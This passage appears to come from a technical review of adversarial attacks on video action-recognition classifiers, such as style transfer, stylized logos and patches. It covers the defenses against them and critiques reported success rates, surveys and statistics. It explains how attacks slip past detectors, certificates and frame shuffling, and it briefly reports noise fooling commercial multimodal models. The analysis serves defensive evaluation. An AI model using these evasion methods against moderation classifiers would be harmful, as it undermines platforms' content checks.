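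In one survey, fifty people rated clean clips only slightly more natural than clips altered by SLA. In another, viewers rated how hard it was to notice something unusual, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Clips with the logo in a corner averaged 4.2 and clips with it in the center 2.7, so the corner penalty helps make the logo harder to notice. But viewers didn't rate Sparse-RS patches or unstylized logos, so the surveys can't show how much stylization contributes to a natural appearance.

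The attacks are also more alike than their descriptions suggest, because SLA's last stage is a random search. But Sparse-RS can move its patch anywhere, while SLA starts with a stylized logo that the reward keeps small and close to a corner. SLA's similar targeted success under those restrictions is impressive, but it may come entirely from the style images and the refinement. If refinement worked just as well from the best of 1,700 randomly chosen corner logos, the policy would be unnecessary.

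## Defenses against stylized videos and patches

In the experiments so far, the victim model classified every clip without first checking it for signs of an attack or cleaning it. A platform could do either, or train the classifier on attacked clips. Each defense depends on an assumption about how attacks change a clip. Researchers designed most of these defenses against faint noise, so the assumption often fails for a new color scheme or a logo in the corner.

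### Looking for frames that disagree

AdvIT, a detector from 2019, is based on the assumption that an attack makes neighboring frames inconsistent. The defender uses optical flow to predict a frame from an earlier one, runs the classifier on the predicted and real frames, and compares the outputs. The outputs should be similar for an ordinary clip, but noise that changes from frame to frame makes them differ.

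ComDefend is based on the assumption that the attack is in the clip's fine detail. One network compresses the clip, which discards much of that detail, and a second network reconstructs the clip. Cao and colleagues tested both defenses in the StyleFool paper. The ranges below cover results for the C3D and I3D classifiers on the UCF-101 and HMDB-51 datasets.

| Attack | AdvIT, area under the curve | Clips that ComDefend restores |
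|---|---|---|
| Plain image attack, extended to video | 95–99% | 85–95% |
| V-BAD | 93–97% | 76–87% |
| Heuristic attack | 92–95% | 74–82% |
| StyleFool | 52–58% | 34–53% |

The area under the curve is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked clip a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. AdvIT is therefore nearly useless against StyleFool. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the temporal loss, which keeps the new style steady from frame to frame.

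That explanation fits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. Untargeted refinement adds almost nothing to the restyled clip, but targeted refinement changes it nearly as much as V-BAD changes an original clip. AdvIT detects V-BAD easily. The description of the test doesn't separate the two types of attack, so AdvIT might detect targeted StyleFool clips better than the table suggests.

*PAT* (2021) trains a detector to compare a frame with the frames before and after it, using ordinary frames with added Gaussian noise as examples of attacks. A detector trained this way would probably also miss a steady change of style, since the restyled frames match their neighbors.

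Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that recognizes images made by generative networks. It flagged only 27% to 29% of StyleFool's clips, and they judge it unsuitable. But it wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of real clips. For C3D on UCF-101, it flagged attacked clips about 100 times as often as real ones, which is a strong signal. At those rates, if a platform received a million uploads, 100 of them restyled by an attacker, the detector would flag about 28 of the restyled clips and 2,600 harmless ones. Human reviewers could check that many, and a lower threshold might catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

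Detection alone doesn't recover the correct label, as *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes about AdvIT. This matters less for moderation, because a person can review the flagged clips.

### Compression, noise and certificates

ComDefend counts as successful only if the classifier gives the rebuilt clip its original label. Against StyleFool on I3D, it succeeds about 50% of the time. Guessing among 101 or 51 classes would restore only about 1% or 2% of the clips, so ComDefend does far better than chance, although Cao and colleagues call its success rate close to blind guessing. It may work this often because an untargeted attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the clip just across the decision boundary, where even a small change may restore the original label. An attacker could reduce this risk by continuing until the classifier assigns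 the wrong label with high confidence.

Randomized smoothing is the one defense in the StyleFool tests that comes with a proof. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a clip and returns the label that the victim model gives most often. If the victim gives that label with probability p > ½, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cao and colleagues used σ = 0.25, so p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32. They estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies. At the usual confidence level of 99.9%, that sample can't establish a p above 0.9993, so the radius can never exceed about 0.8.

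A change of length 0.8 is tiny on a clip with 602,112 values. The typical changes reported for C3D on UCF-101 correspond to lengths of roughly 23 to 31 for V-BAD and 116 to 171 for StyleFool, so the certificate covers neither attack. The smoothed classifiers still labeled 45% to 51% of V-BAD's clips correctly, compared with 54% to 66% of clean clips and only 7% to 13% of StyleFool's. The defender's noise, with a length of about 194, probably masks V-BAD's much fainter pattern, which would explain the good result that the certificate can't.

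The robustness certificate doesn't cover changes as large as StyleFool's, although Cao and colleagues write that StyleFool breaks it. A certificate could also limit changes to something other than pixel values. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) considers small changes to a clip's optical flow, not new colors or a pasted logo.

### Why training against faint noise need not help

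In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to label the attacked clips correctly. For bounded noise, the training problem is

minimize over θ: the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the training loss and θ is the classifier's weights. The maximum covers only changes of up to ε in each pixel value. With ε = 4/255, that limit is about 0.016, while an untargeted StyleFool attack changes a typical value by 0.15. The classifier may learn to ignore faint noise and still rely on colors and textures.

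A defender could add restyled clips to the training data. Cao and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because an attacker can choose among countless style images. But training on every style wouldn't be necessary if a varied sample made the classifier rely less on color and texture. They didn't test this. The computation required is another obstacle. As Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *VideoPure*, the defender has to generate new attacks throughout training, and video networks already take a lot of computation to train.

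### Finding or covering a patch

Local gradient smoothing relies on a patch having sharper detail than the rest of the picture. "Gradient" here means the difference between neighboring pixels, not the victim model's gradient. The defender finds blocks with large differences and suppresses them before classification. This should work well against Sparse-RS, which fills its patch with squares of fully saturated color. Stylized logos are harder to defend against, because the smoothness loss in style transfer penalizes large differences between neighboring pixels.

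PatchCleanser assumes that the patch fits inside an area of known size, but assumes nothing about its appearance. The defender prepares a set of masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. In the first round, the classifier labels the clip under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defender accepts that label. If they disagree, the defender takes each masked clip with a minority label and adds every mask to it in turn. If all the second-round labels for a clip match its minority label, the defender accepts that label, reasoning that the first mask hid the patch. If no minority label passes this test, the defender accepts the majority label from the first round.

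This method also guarantees that no patch that fits under a mask can change the answer, provided the classifier labels the clean clip correctly under every pair of masks. For a logo up to 32 pixels wide in a frame of 112 by 112 pixels, 36 masks are enough, each 45 pixels wide. One mask hides 16% of the frame and two can hide 32%, so the classifier has to recognize the action from the rest.

The logos in LogoStyleFool and SLA stay in one place throughout the clip, so the same masks can cover every frame. These attacks can therefore beat PatchCleanser only if the masks are too small for the logo or the classifier already fails on a clean clip with two masks. In the second case, the classifier handles missing areas poorly, and a better logo makes no difference. STDE's patches are harder to cover, because they can fill a third of a frame and vary between frames.

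Tang and colleagues also describe PatchZero, which detects the patch and blanks it out. They note that it depends on locating the patch accurately, and that the blanked-out area could mislead the classifier. They cite but do not test two newer video defenses, a 2024 method based on compressive sensing and a 2025 detector built on a video transformer.

### Shuffling the frames

Temporal shuffling assumes that a classifier can recognize most actions with the frames out of order, and that shuffling the frames stops an attack from working. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), using 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that four classifiers all labeled correctly.

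The first assumption held up well. The classifiers still got 62% to 69% right on clips made of a single repeated frame, and they did better on shuffled clips. A clip of horse riding kept its label in all 100 random orders because the horse and the farm were enough to identify it. A clip of someone eating chips in front of a plain wall lost its label much more easily.

For the second, they attacked the clips with faint noise computed from the victim's gradients, which reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Shuffling raised accuracy above 50% for three of the four classifiers.

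The noise in that test could differ from frame to frame. When Hwang and colleagues forced it to be the same in every frame, it still fooled the classifiers on 72.5% to 91.7% of clips, compared with 91.7% to 99.7% for noise that could vary. Shuffling the frames doesn't change a pattern that repeats in every frame, so an attacker can get around much of the defense by accepting a lower success rate. SLA's logos also repeat in every frame, which Tang and colleagues give as the reason shuffling does little against them.

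### Rereading the patch results

Tang and colleagues tested five attacks against gradient smoothing, PatchCleanser and shuffling. For each combination, they report only the average of the targeted and untargeted success rates. For a fair comparison, the first column below gives the same average without a defense for C3D on UCF-101.

| Attack | No defense | Gradient smoothing | PatchCleanser | Shuffling |
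|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLA | 80.5% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 57.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 77.5% | 33.0% | 48.5% | 37.5% |
| Scrolling comments | 51.0% | 30.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| PatchAttack | 42.5% | 27.0% | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| Adv-watermark | 35.5% | 34.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that SLA resists defenses best. It has the highest rate in most columns, but it also had the highest rate before any defense, and it lost 28 points under gradient smoothing. Oddly, Adv-watermark appears to gain 23 points when the defender shuffles the frames. It also gains 18 to 24 points in the other five combinations of victim and dataset, so this isn't a chance result.

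A defense can raise an attack's success rate by causing errors of its own. If shuffling made the classifier mislabel every clip, the untargeted rate would be 100%. But errors from shuffling would rarely produce the one chosen label out of 101, so the targeted rate would stay near its undefended 2%, and the average of the two rates would be 51%. For the average to reach 58.5%, the targeted rate would have to be at least 17%. The reported figures exceed the limit calculated this way in five of the six combinations, so the defense's own errors can't fully explain them.

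The percentages may instead count only clips that fooled the undefended classifier. Adv-watermark had two targeted successes and 69 untargeted ones. If one of the two and 46 of the 69 survived shuffling, the survival rates would be 50% and 67%, which average 58.5%.

The LogoStyleFool supplement supports the same reading. Cao and colleagues remove the refinement stage and report an average of over 58% against gradient smoothing and PatchCleanser, and over 66% for untargeted attacks alone, which implies about 50% for targeted attacks. Without any defense, that version of the attack reached the target on only 5% to 18% of clips. A defense is very unlikely to triple a targeted success rate, so the 50% is probably the share of successful attacks that survived the defense.

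If this reading is right, the fall from 80.5% to 52.5% for SLA compares two different things. Under gradient smoothing, SLA's success rate over all clips would be between 35% and 50%, depending on how the survivors divide between targeted and untargeted attacks. The rate for Sparse-RS would be 19% to 32%, so SLA would still have the higher rate, as expected from SLA's smoother logos. Adv-watermark's rate would fall to between 7% and 35% under shuffling, and its puzzling gain would disappear.

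To judge a defense, readers need separate success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks, as well as the classifier's accuracy on clean clips with the defense on. In the StyleFool tests, classifiers defended with randomized smoothing mislabeled 34% to 46% of clean clips, so an untargeted attack that changed nothing would have had the same success rate. Neither of the logo papers reports this baseline for its patch defenses.

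### What VCR-Bench measured

The VCR-Bench paper by Plinskiy and colleagues compares six simple defenses on 100 Kinetics-400 videos and averages the results over the benchmark's classifiers. Its defense table doesn't include StyleFool, patches or query-based attacks. It also omits two defenses that the software includes, VideoPure and randomized smoothing.

For each test, the table gives the share of all videos still labeled correctly and the attack's success rate among videos that were labeled correctly before the attack. Dividing that share by one minus the success rate gives the clean accuracy under each defense. The results agree closely across six of the seven attacks, which suggests the calculation is sound. The accuracies under attack below are for I-FGSM, which follows the victim model's gradient in small steps, and for an attack by Korhonen and colleagues.

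| Defense | Clean accuracy (calculated) | Accuracy under I-FGSM | Accuracy under Korhonen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Crop and resize | 74% | 9.2% | 56.0% |
| Rotate | 69% | 14.0% | 58.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 5.2% | 34.7% |
| Shuffle frames | 74% | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Flip | 74% | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| Median over neighboring frames | 70% | 3.8% | 8.7% |

Cropping and resizing does not measurably reduce accuracy and stops most of the Korhonen attacks, but hardly any of the I-FGSM ones. The median filter lowers accuracy by four points and makes the classifier slightly easier to fool. Shuffling does not reduce accuracy on clean clips, as Hwang and colleagues also found, but here it gives almost no protection against I-FGSM.

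The difference probably comes from what the attacker knew. Hwang and colleagues computed their noise without shuffling and applied the defense afterward. Plinskiy and colleagues ran the attack against the defended classifier whenever the defense allowed it.

### Attacks designed around the defense

An adaptive attack takes the defense into account. The attacker treats the cleaning step P and the classifier f as one model, F(x) = f(P(x)), and attacks that model. If P has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the real P to get the classifier's answer but compute the gradient as if P left the clip unchanged. If P is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

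In the VideoPure experiments, two classifiers tested on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 kept 74% to 86% accuracy on shuffled clips under a standard gradient attack (PGD). Accuracy fell to between 4% and 13% when the attacker took the shuffling into account. The temporal translation attack by Wei and colleagues lowered accuracy about as much without any knowledge of the defense, because it already averages gradients over versions of the clip shifted in time.

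VideoPure itself relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to make realistic videos by removing noise step by step. Earlier defenses of this type, developed for images, add enough random noise to hide the attack and let the diffusion model clean up. If z₀ is a compact encoding of the clip, the noisy version at step t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise,

where ᾱ_t shrinks from 1 toward 0 as t grows. A large t hides more of the attack but also destroys more of the action.

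VideoPure replaces the random noise with noise that the diffusion model predicts for the first frame, copied to every frame. This preserves more of the video's structure. The cleaning process produces seven versions of the clip. VideoPure pushes each one away from the encoded input to remove the attack, and uses optical flow to keep neighboring frames consistent. The classifier labels all seven, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Cleaning a clip took 8.5 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for the strongest of the older diffusion defenses.

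The table lists VideoPure's accuracy on clean clips and under attack. The last column gives its lowest accuracy under any of the six main attacks that Jiang and colleagues tried.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean | PGD | Adaptive PGD | Lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local network, UCF-101 | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 55.4% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 63.4% |
| Non-local network, Kinetics-400 | 91% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 61.0% |
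| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 66.0% |

In every row, the attacker who knows about the defense does worse than the one who doesn't. In two cases, the classifier even does better on attacked clips than on clean ones. An attacker who knows the defense can always ignore it and run the ordinary attack, so these results can't reflect real robustness. The adaptive attack must be following a misleading gradient.

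Another test supports this. When Jiang and colleagues raised the noise limit from 4/255 to 16/255, accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 94.1% to 73.3%, as expected, but accuracy under adaptive PGD stayed at 100%. The adaptive attack gained nothing from a limit four times as high, so its search was ineffective. The researchers say they designed VideoPure to trap attacks in local optima. That may thwart gradient attacks, but it leaves open whether a better search would succeed.

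The lowest result is therefore more informative than the 82.3% average that the paper emphasizes. On this measure, VideoPure still looks better than the older diffusion defense by 7 to 22 percentage points. In the transfer test, where the attacker had no access to the victim model or the defense, VideoPure raised accuracy from 32.3% to 50.8%, slightly above the older defense's 48.7%.

All these attacks use bounded noise. A restyled clip or a logo is harder for a diffusion model to distinguish from ordinary video, since plenty of ordinary videos have odd colors or logos. VideoPure would stop such an attack only if it happened to change the style or blur the logo. Testing it against StyleFool and SLA would show whether that happens often enough to matter.

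### Defenses against an attacker who sends queries

A query-based attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient through the defense or even know that it exists. If the service cleans every clip before classifying it, its answers already reflect the cleaning. The ComDefend results above come from a weaker attack, which optimized clips against the undefended classifier before the defender cleaned them. Attacks, including V-BAD, might do better if they queried the defended system from the start.

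A random defense, such as random frame sampling, hides small differences between the classifier's answers. Suppose the defense makes the reported confidence vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an attacker wants to detect a 0.005 improvement from a small edit. To make that difference twice its standard error, the attacker needs about 800 queries with the edit and 800 without. A budget of 300,000 queries would allow fewer than 190 such comparisons. SLA's refinement stage depends on thousands of small comparisons, so a random defense could make it much less effective. Choosing a logo or a style is less sensitive to the noise because those changes can move the confidence much further.

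A service could also look for attacks in the sequence of queries it receives. A targeted StyleFool attack on C3D sends about 65,000 clips, most of them nearly identical to the one before. LogoStyleFool and SLA start their targeted attacks with around 2,000 or more motionless clips of colored blocks, which few ordinary users would upload. The service could store a compact fingerprint of each recent clip and block accounts that submit too many similar ones, but attackers could spread their queries over many accounts. None of the attack papers tests this defense. Such a limit wouldn't stop FeatureFool, which sends no queries, or the untargeted StyleFool clips that work on the first try.

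Defenders can also adapt to a known attack. In targeted attacks, SLA's logos lie on average 8.8 pixels from a corner of the frame, so a 45-pixel mask in that corner would cover a typical logo. The defender could mask each corner in turn and flag clips whose label changes, which takes five runs of the classifier instead of PatchCleanser's 36 or more. Attackers could then drop the penalty that keeps logos near the corners. This would lower SLA's success rate only slightly but make the logo easier to notice.

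## What the reported success rates measure

A reported success rate depends on the attack, but also on which clips the researchers sampled, which classifier they attacked and how easily any alteration to a clip changes that classifier's prediction.

### How much a hundred clips can show

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly drawn clips, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

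A success rate of 50% measured on 100 clips has a 95% margin of error of 9.8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The usual formula for this margin is unreliable near 100%, but an exact calculation shows that StyleFool's 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 96%. To detect a difference between attacks with true success rates of 50% and 60% four times out of five, researchers would need to test each attack on about 390 clips.

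Fewer clips can be enough if both attacks run on the same ones, because clips that both attacks or neither flip don't affect the difference. SLA succeeded on 65% of targeted clips against C3D on UCF-101, and Sparse-RS on 57%. A lead of eight clips would be hard to explain by chance if SLA alone flipped 9 and Sparse-RS alone flipped 1, but easy to explain by chance if those counts were 26 and 18. The papers give only the totals, so readers can't tell which case applies.

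LogoStyleFool is one of the few attacks with two runs to compare, the original by Cao and colleagues and a rerun by Tang and colleagues for the SLA paper. These are the targeted success rates, each measured on 100 clips.

| Victim and dataset | LogoStyleFool paper, two versions | Rerun in the SLA paper |
|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 49% and 58% | 44% |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 42% and 31% | 37% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 63% and 73% | 46% |
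| I3D, HMDB-51 | 69% and 64% | 43% |

The SLA paper's tables don't specify which version the team reran. For C3D on UCF-101, the drop from 49% to 44% could easily be chance, and the drop from 58% to 44% is borderline. The gaps of 17 to 27 points on HMDB-51 are too large to be sampling error alone. The attacked models are probably the same trained networks, since all four accuracies match to two decimal places. The clips, target labels, code or settings may have changed, but the paper doesn't discuss the gap.

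The new clips don't seem to have been harder to attack in general. Both papers report untargeted results for three rival attacks in the same four settings, and 11 of those 12 success rates were higher in the second paper. Adv-watermark, for example, rose from 46% to 69% against C3D on UCF-101. A success rate can thus change by more than 20 points even when a team with some of the same members reruns an attack on what look like the same classifiers, so a 10-point lead over an attack from another paper is very weak evidence that the new attack is better.

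Average query counts are also uncertain. Cao and colleagues report that StyleFool's targeted attacks on C3D and UCF-101 took between 1,284 and 248,131 queries per clip, but they don't give the standard deviation. If it were as large as the average, the average's margin of error would be about 20% for 100 clips and 40% for the 25 clips in their style-selection tests.

Attacks also involve random choices, so results can vary between runs on the same clips. *From Pretrain to Pain* reports three runs with different random seeds. In one test, its attack cut the average score of four action detectors from about 51 to 1.5 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. The best competing attack left the average at 5.5, so the difference between the two attacks is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Repeating a query-based attack takes far more work. One targeted StyleFool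 run on 100 clips takes about 6.5 million queries, which may explain why the samples are small.

### Two classifiers called I3D

The I3D model that StyleFool attacked was 87.6% accurate on UCF-101, while the one in the LogoStyleFool and SLA papers was 61.7% accurate. On HMDB-51, the figures were 62.5% and 47.9%. The C3D models' accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on either dataset, so C3D results are easier to compare across these papers.

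Excluding the clips that a weak victim already misclassifies doesn't fully correct for its weakness, because it may classify many of the remaining clips correctly by only a small margin. The SLA results fit this explanation. Before the refinement stage, the less accurate of the two victims had the higher untargeted success rate on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Less accurate victim | Untargeted success | More accurate victim | Untargeted success |
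|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | I3D, 61.7% | 88% | C3D, 83.5% | 80% |
| HMDB-51 | I3D, 47.9% | 96% | C3D, 66.8% | 88% |
| Kinetics-400 | C3D, 59.5% | 87% | I3D, 71.8% | 83% |
| Kinetics-700 | C3D, 44.7% | 89% | I3D, 67.7% | 85% |

Individually, most of these gaps could be due to chance, and four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. Targeted attacks don't show the same pattern. After refinement, C3D was easier to fool on all four datasets, even the two where it was more accurate. A victim model's low accuracy therefore seems to inflate mainly the untargeted success rates.

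### Do newer classifiers hold up better?

VCR-Bench, a November 2026 conference paper by Plinskiy and colleagues, compares 19 classifiers on 100 Kinetics-400 clips. It averages each classifier's results over several targeted attacks that account for any defense. These are seven of the 19 classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean clips | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
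| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| Video Swin | 74.8% | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| TSN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

More accurate classifiers are only slightly harder to attack. Across all 19 classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and attack success rate is about −0.15. UniFormerV2 is the most accurate, yet attacks succeed on it more often than on TSM, a much older design. Newer architectures are no more resistant either. Attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average against the seven mainly convolutional networks and 66% against the other twelve.

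TAdaFormer looks like an exception, but its lead in resisting attacks may partly reflect the limit on attack length. Attacks on it ran for 18.9 steps on average, compared with 11.0 for the AMD classifier, and gradient attacks had to stop after 20. Longer attacks might close some of the gap. Plinskiy and colleagues note that TAdaFormer's attacked clips were also more visibly distorted, and infer that fooling it takes a larger change. The extra distortion could also come from failed attacks, which keep changing the clip until they reach the limit.

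The comparison doesn't show how these classifiers would handle a stylized patch. The benchmark limits gradient attacks to pixel changes of 8/255 and black-box attacks to 200 iterations, while SLA may use up to 300,000 queries. None of the 14 attacks in the software pastes in a logo, and the model table averages over attacks, so it can't isolate the effect of style. The table also omits C3D and I3D, so it can't show whether these commonly attacked models are easier to fool than their successors.

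*From Pretrain to Pain* (November 2025) tests faint noise against larger systems built on public video networks. The strongest version of the attack cut the score of AdaTAD, which finds when actions happen in long videos, from 53.2 to 3.1. AdaTAD is a fine-tuned copy of the network that supplied the gradients, so the attacker had access to a model closely related to the target.

Results varied more for VideoLLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. The attack flipped 42% of its correct answers on average over 20 kinds of question, but 79% on questions about fine distinctions between actions and only 13% on questions about whether an object was present. In a separate action-recognition test, the rate was 71.88%, which matches 23 out of 32 clips. The researchers drew 100 clips but counted only those the model had answered correctly before the attack, so the margin of error is about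 16 points. Large recent models are clearly still vulnerable to noise over the whole picture, but these tests don't establish whether a small logo would fool them as easily.

### Would an ordinary change do the same?

More than half of StyleFool's restyled clips fool C3D without further search, and the logo attacks keep untargeted success rates above 90% even with random style images. If almost any unusual image fools the classifier, untargeted success may partly measure how poorly it handles ordinary changes in appearance.

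Research on still images gives a reason to expect this. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images of objects with the wrong texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted how often the networks classified them by shape ("cat") or by texture ("elephant"). *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) notes that standard networks such as ResNet-50 classify by texture on 70% to 80% of trials. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a later test of 52 networks. Some newer ones relied more on shape, but even these were substantially more biased toward texture than people.

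The measured strength of texture bias depends on the test. The usual score discards trials where the network gives neither the shape label nor the texture label. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), all the networks preferred shape once the researchers removed the influence of background texture. *Visual Anagrams* gives reason for caution about training a classifier on restyled pictures as a defense. This training raised the shape score about as much as masking the background in the test pictures did, and the retrained network still relied on small textured patches.

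Texture bias also can't fully explain the style attacks. If classifiers simply followed texture, restyling a clip after an image from the target class should often produce the target label. In the LocalStyleFool experiments, this happened immediately on only a little over 8% of clips, while 53% of the clips in untargeted attacks got some wrong label. Restyling seems better at destroying evidence for the right action than at adding evidence for another, though the comparison is rough because the two kinds of attack chose their style images differently.

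*Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) provides versions of a diving video dataset that isolate either shape or texture, so researchers can test which one a classifier uses. Running the attacked C3D and I3D networks on similar clips would show how much they depend on texture.

The more direct control is to make an ordinary change to each clip and count how many labels flip. For StyleFool, this could be a common color filter that alters the clip by the same amount as the attack. For SLA, it could be an unstylized logo of the same size in the same corner. A broader version could use the datasets described in *Advancing robustness in visual perception* (2025), from UCF CRCV, a computer vision center at the University of Central Florida. These include copies of UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 with 90 kinds of perturbation, and a set of clips with naturally occurring shifts in appearance.

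A control that uses ordinary logos needs as many tries per clip as the attack. Suppose 1 in 100 ordinary logos changes the label of a given clip. A test with one logo per clip would make the classifier look 99% reliable, but an attacker who tried 300 random logos would have a 95% chance of finding one that works. If ordinary logos changed the label of 90% of clips after as many queries as SLA uses, and SLA changed 96%, its styles, policy and refinement would together have added only six percentage points. Neither logo paper includes this comparison.

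Targeted success rates are less open to this doubt, because an ordinary change to a video will rarely produce a specific label chosen in advance. SLA's 65% targeted rate is therefore better evidence of a working attack than its 96% untargeted rate.

### What viewers noticed

The claim that viewers hardly notice these attacks rests mainly on surveys. Cao and colleagues recruited 160 people for StyleFool, half to test naturalness and half to test realness. In the naturalness test, each person rated 10 attacked and 10 clean clips on a five-point scale. Attacked clips got a positive rating 51% of the time and clean clips 57%. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of ratings, gave p = 0.07.

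Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacked clips remain comfortable to watch. But p = 0.07 means that if viewers found both kinds equally natural, a difference at least this large would still appear 7% of the time, which doesn't show that viewers did find them equally natural. A survey of five people would almost never find a significant difference, so by the same reasoning almost any attack would seem invisible.

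If all 80 people rated every clip and the ratings were independent, there would be 800 ratings for each kind of clip, and the 95% range for the difference would run from about 1 to 11 points. This range is only a rough guide, because each person gave 20 ratings and those aren't independent. To show equivalence, the researchers would have to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant and show that the whole range lies within it. If they chose 5 points, this range would be too wide. Viewers in the later LocalStyleFool survey also rated StyleFool's clips lower than clean ones.

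In the realness test, people saw an attacked clip beside its original and had five answers to choose from.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Correctly picked the original as the real one | 32% |
| Picked the attacked clip as the real one | 31% |
| Both real | 25% |
| Both unreal | 4% |
| Unable to judge | 8% |

Cao and colleagues write that 32% is much lower than random guessing, but someone who picked at random among all five options would be right 20% of the time. The claim would be true if people guessed only between the first two options, because they would then be right 50% of the time. Someone who always answered "both real" would never be right.

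The paper also reports an accuracy of 50.5%. This figure matches the table if each video is scored separately and "unable to judge" answers are excluded. But under that scoring, "both real" and "both unreal" answers always score exactly 50%, which pulls the overall accuracy toward 50% regardless of what people can see.

The survey does contain better evidence for the attack. Among people who named one clip as real and the other as unreal, 32 out of every 63 were right, or 51%. Guessing between the two would give 50%, so these viewers apparently couldn't tell which clip was the original. They may still have noticed that the colors differed.

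Tang and colleagues recruited 100 people for SLA and split them between two tests. In the naturalness test, clean clips did slightly better overall, but on HMDB-51 a larger share of attacked clips scored 4 or more. The team reports no significance test. Each person saw 30 clips from three datasets, probably about five attacked and five clean clips from each, so the choice of clips could easily determine whether attacked or clean clips looked better.

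In the second test, people saw both versions, learned which one was attacked and rated whether the attack affected the video's meaning. More than half of the attacked clips were rated "very unaffected". Fewer than 20% on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and fewer than 30% on Kinetics-400, were rated as showing some effect. Knowing which version was attacked may have made people stricter, but the question is also vague. Asking a separate group to name the action in the attacked clips, without showing them the originals, would directly test whether the attack preserved the meaning.

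In the survey comparing corner logos with central ones, viewers also watched 20 clean clips, but the paper doesn't report their average score. Without that average, readers can't tell from the scores how close corner logos come to being unnoticeable.

### Deployed services and re-recorded video

None of the papers on video style transfer or patches discussed so far reports a test on a deployed service. Tang and colleagues state that they used only open-source models and public datasets. This is understandable for ethical reasons, but it leaves the practical threat unmeasured.

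*From Pretrain to Pain* provides the closest evidence. Noise computed on a public image network changed 48.8% of Gemini-2.0-flash's correct action-recognition answers and 33.3% of GPT5-mini's. Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models. The noise limit was 16/255, twice that of the main experiments. Each rate is based on at most 100 clips, so its margin of error is at least 9 or 10 percentage points. It would also help to know how often the two models change a correct answer when asked again or given random noise of the same strength. The test involved neither style transfer nor patches, and the models answered questions about actions rather than filtering uploads.

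One of StyleFool's settings would work poorly with uploaded video files. To estimate gradients, Cao and colleagues add trial noise of size 10⁻⁶ in targeted attacks and 10⁻³ in untargeted ones, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary video file stores only 256 levels per color, about 0.004 apart. Rounding would erase virtually all of the targeted noise and most of the untargeted noise, so the two queries in a pair would often contain the same video. The experiments must therefore have passed unrounded values directly to the classifier. An attacker limited to ordinary files could use larger noise, but the reported query counts don't show how many queries that would take.

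Re-recording is even harder, because the change has to survive being shown on a screen, filmed and compressed again. Both logo papers argue that patches are more practical in the physical world than changes to the whole picture, but their experiments add the logos digitally, and neither reports filming one. StyleFool cites an over-the-air flickering attack by Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) but classes it as white-box, meaning that the attacker needs access to the victim model's internals.

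A logo's overall colors would probably survive re-recording better than the small pixel changes added during refinement. In LogoStyleFool's untargeted attacks, refinement changes a typical pixel value by about 0.006, or 1.5 of the 256 levels, and the attack stops as soon as the label flips, so compression alone could undo its effect. Researchers could test this by compressing or re-filming their successful clips and running them through the same classifier again, which requires no live service.
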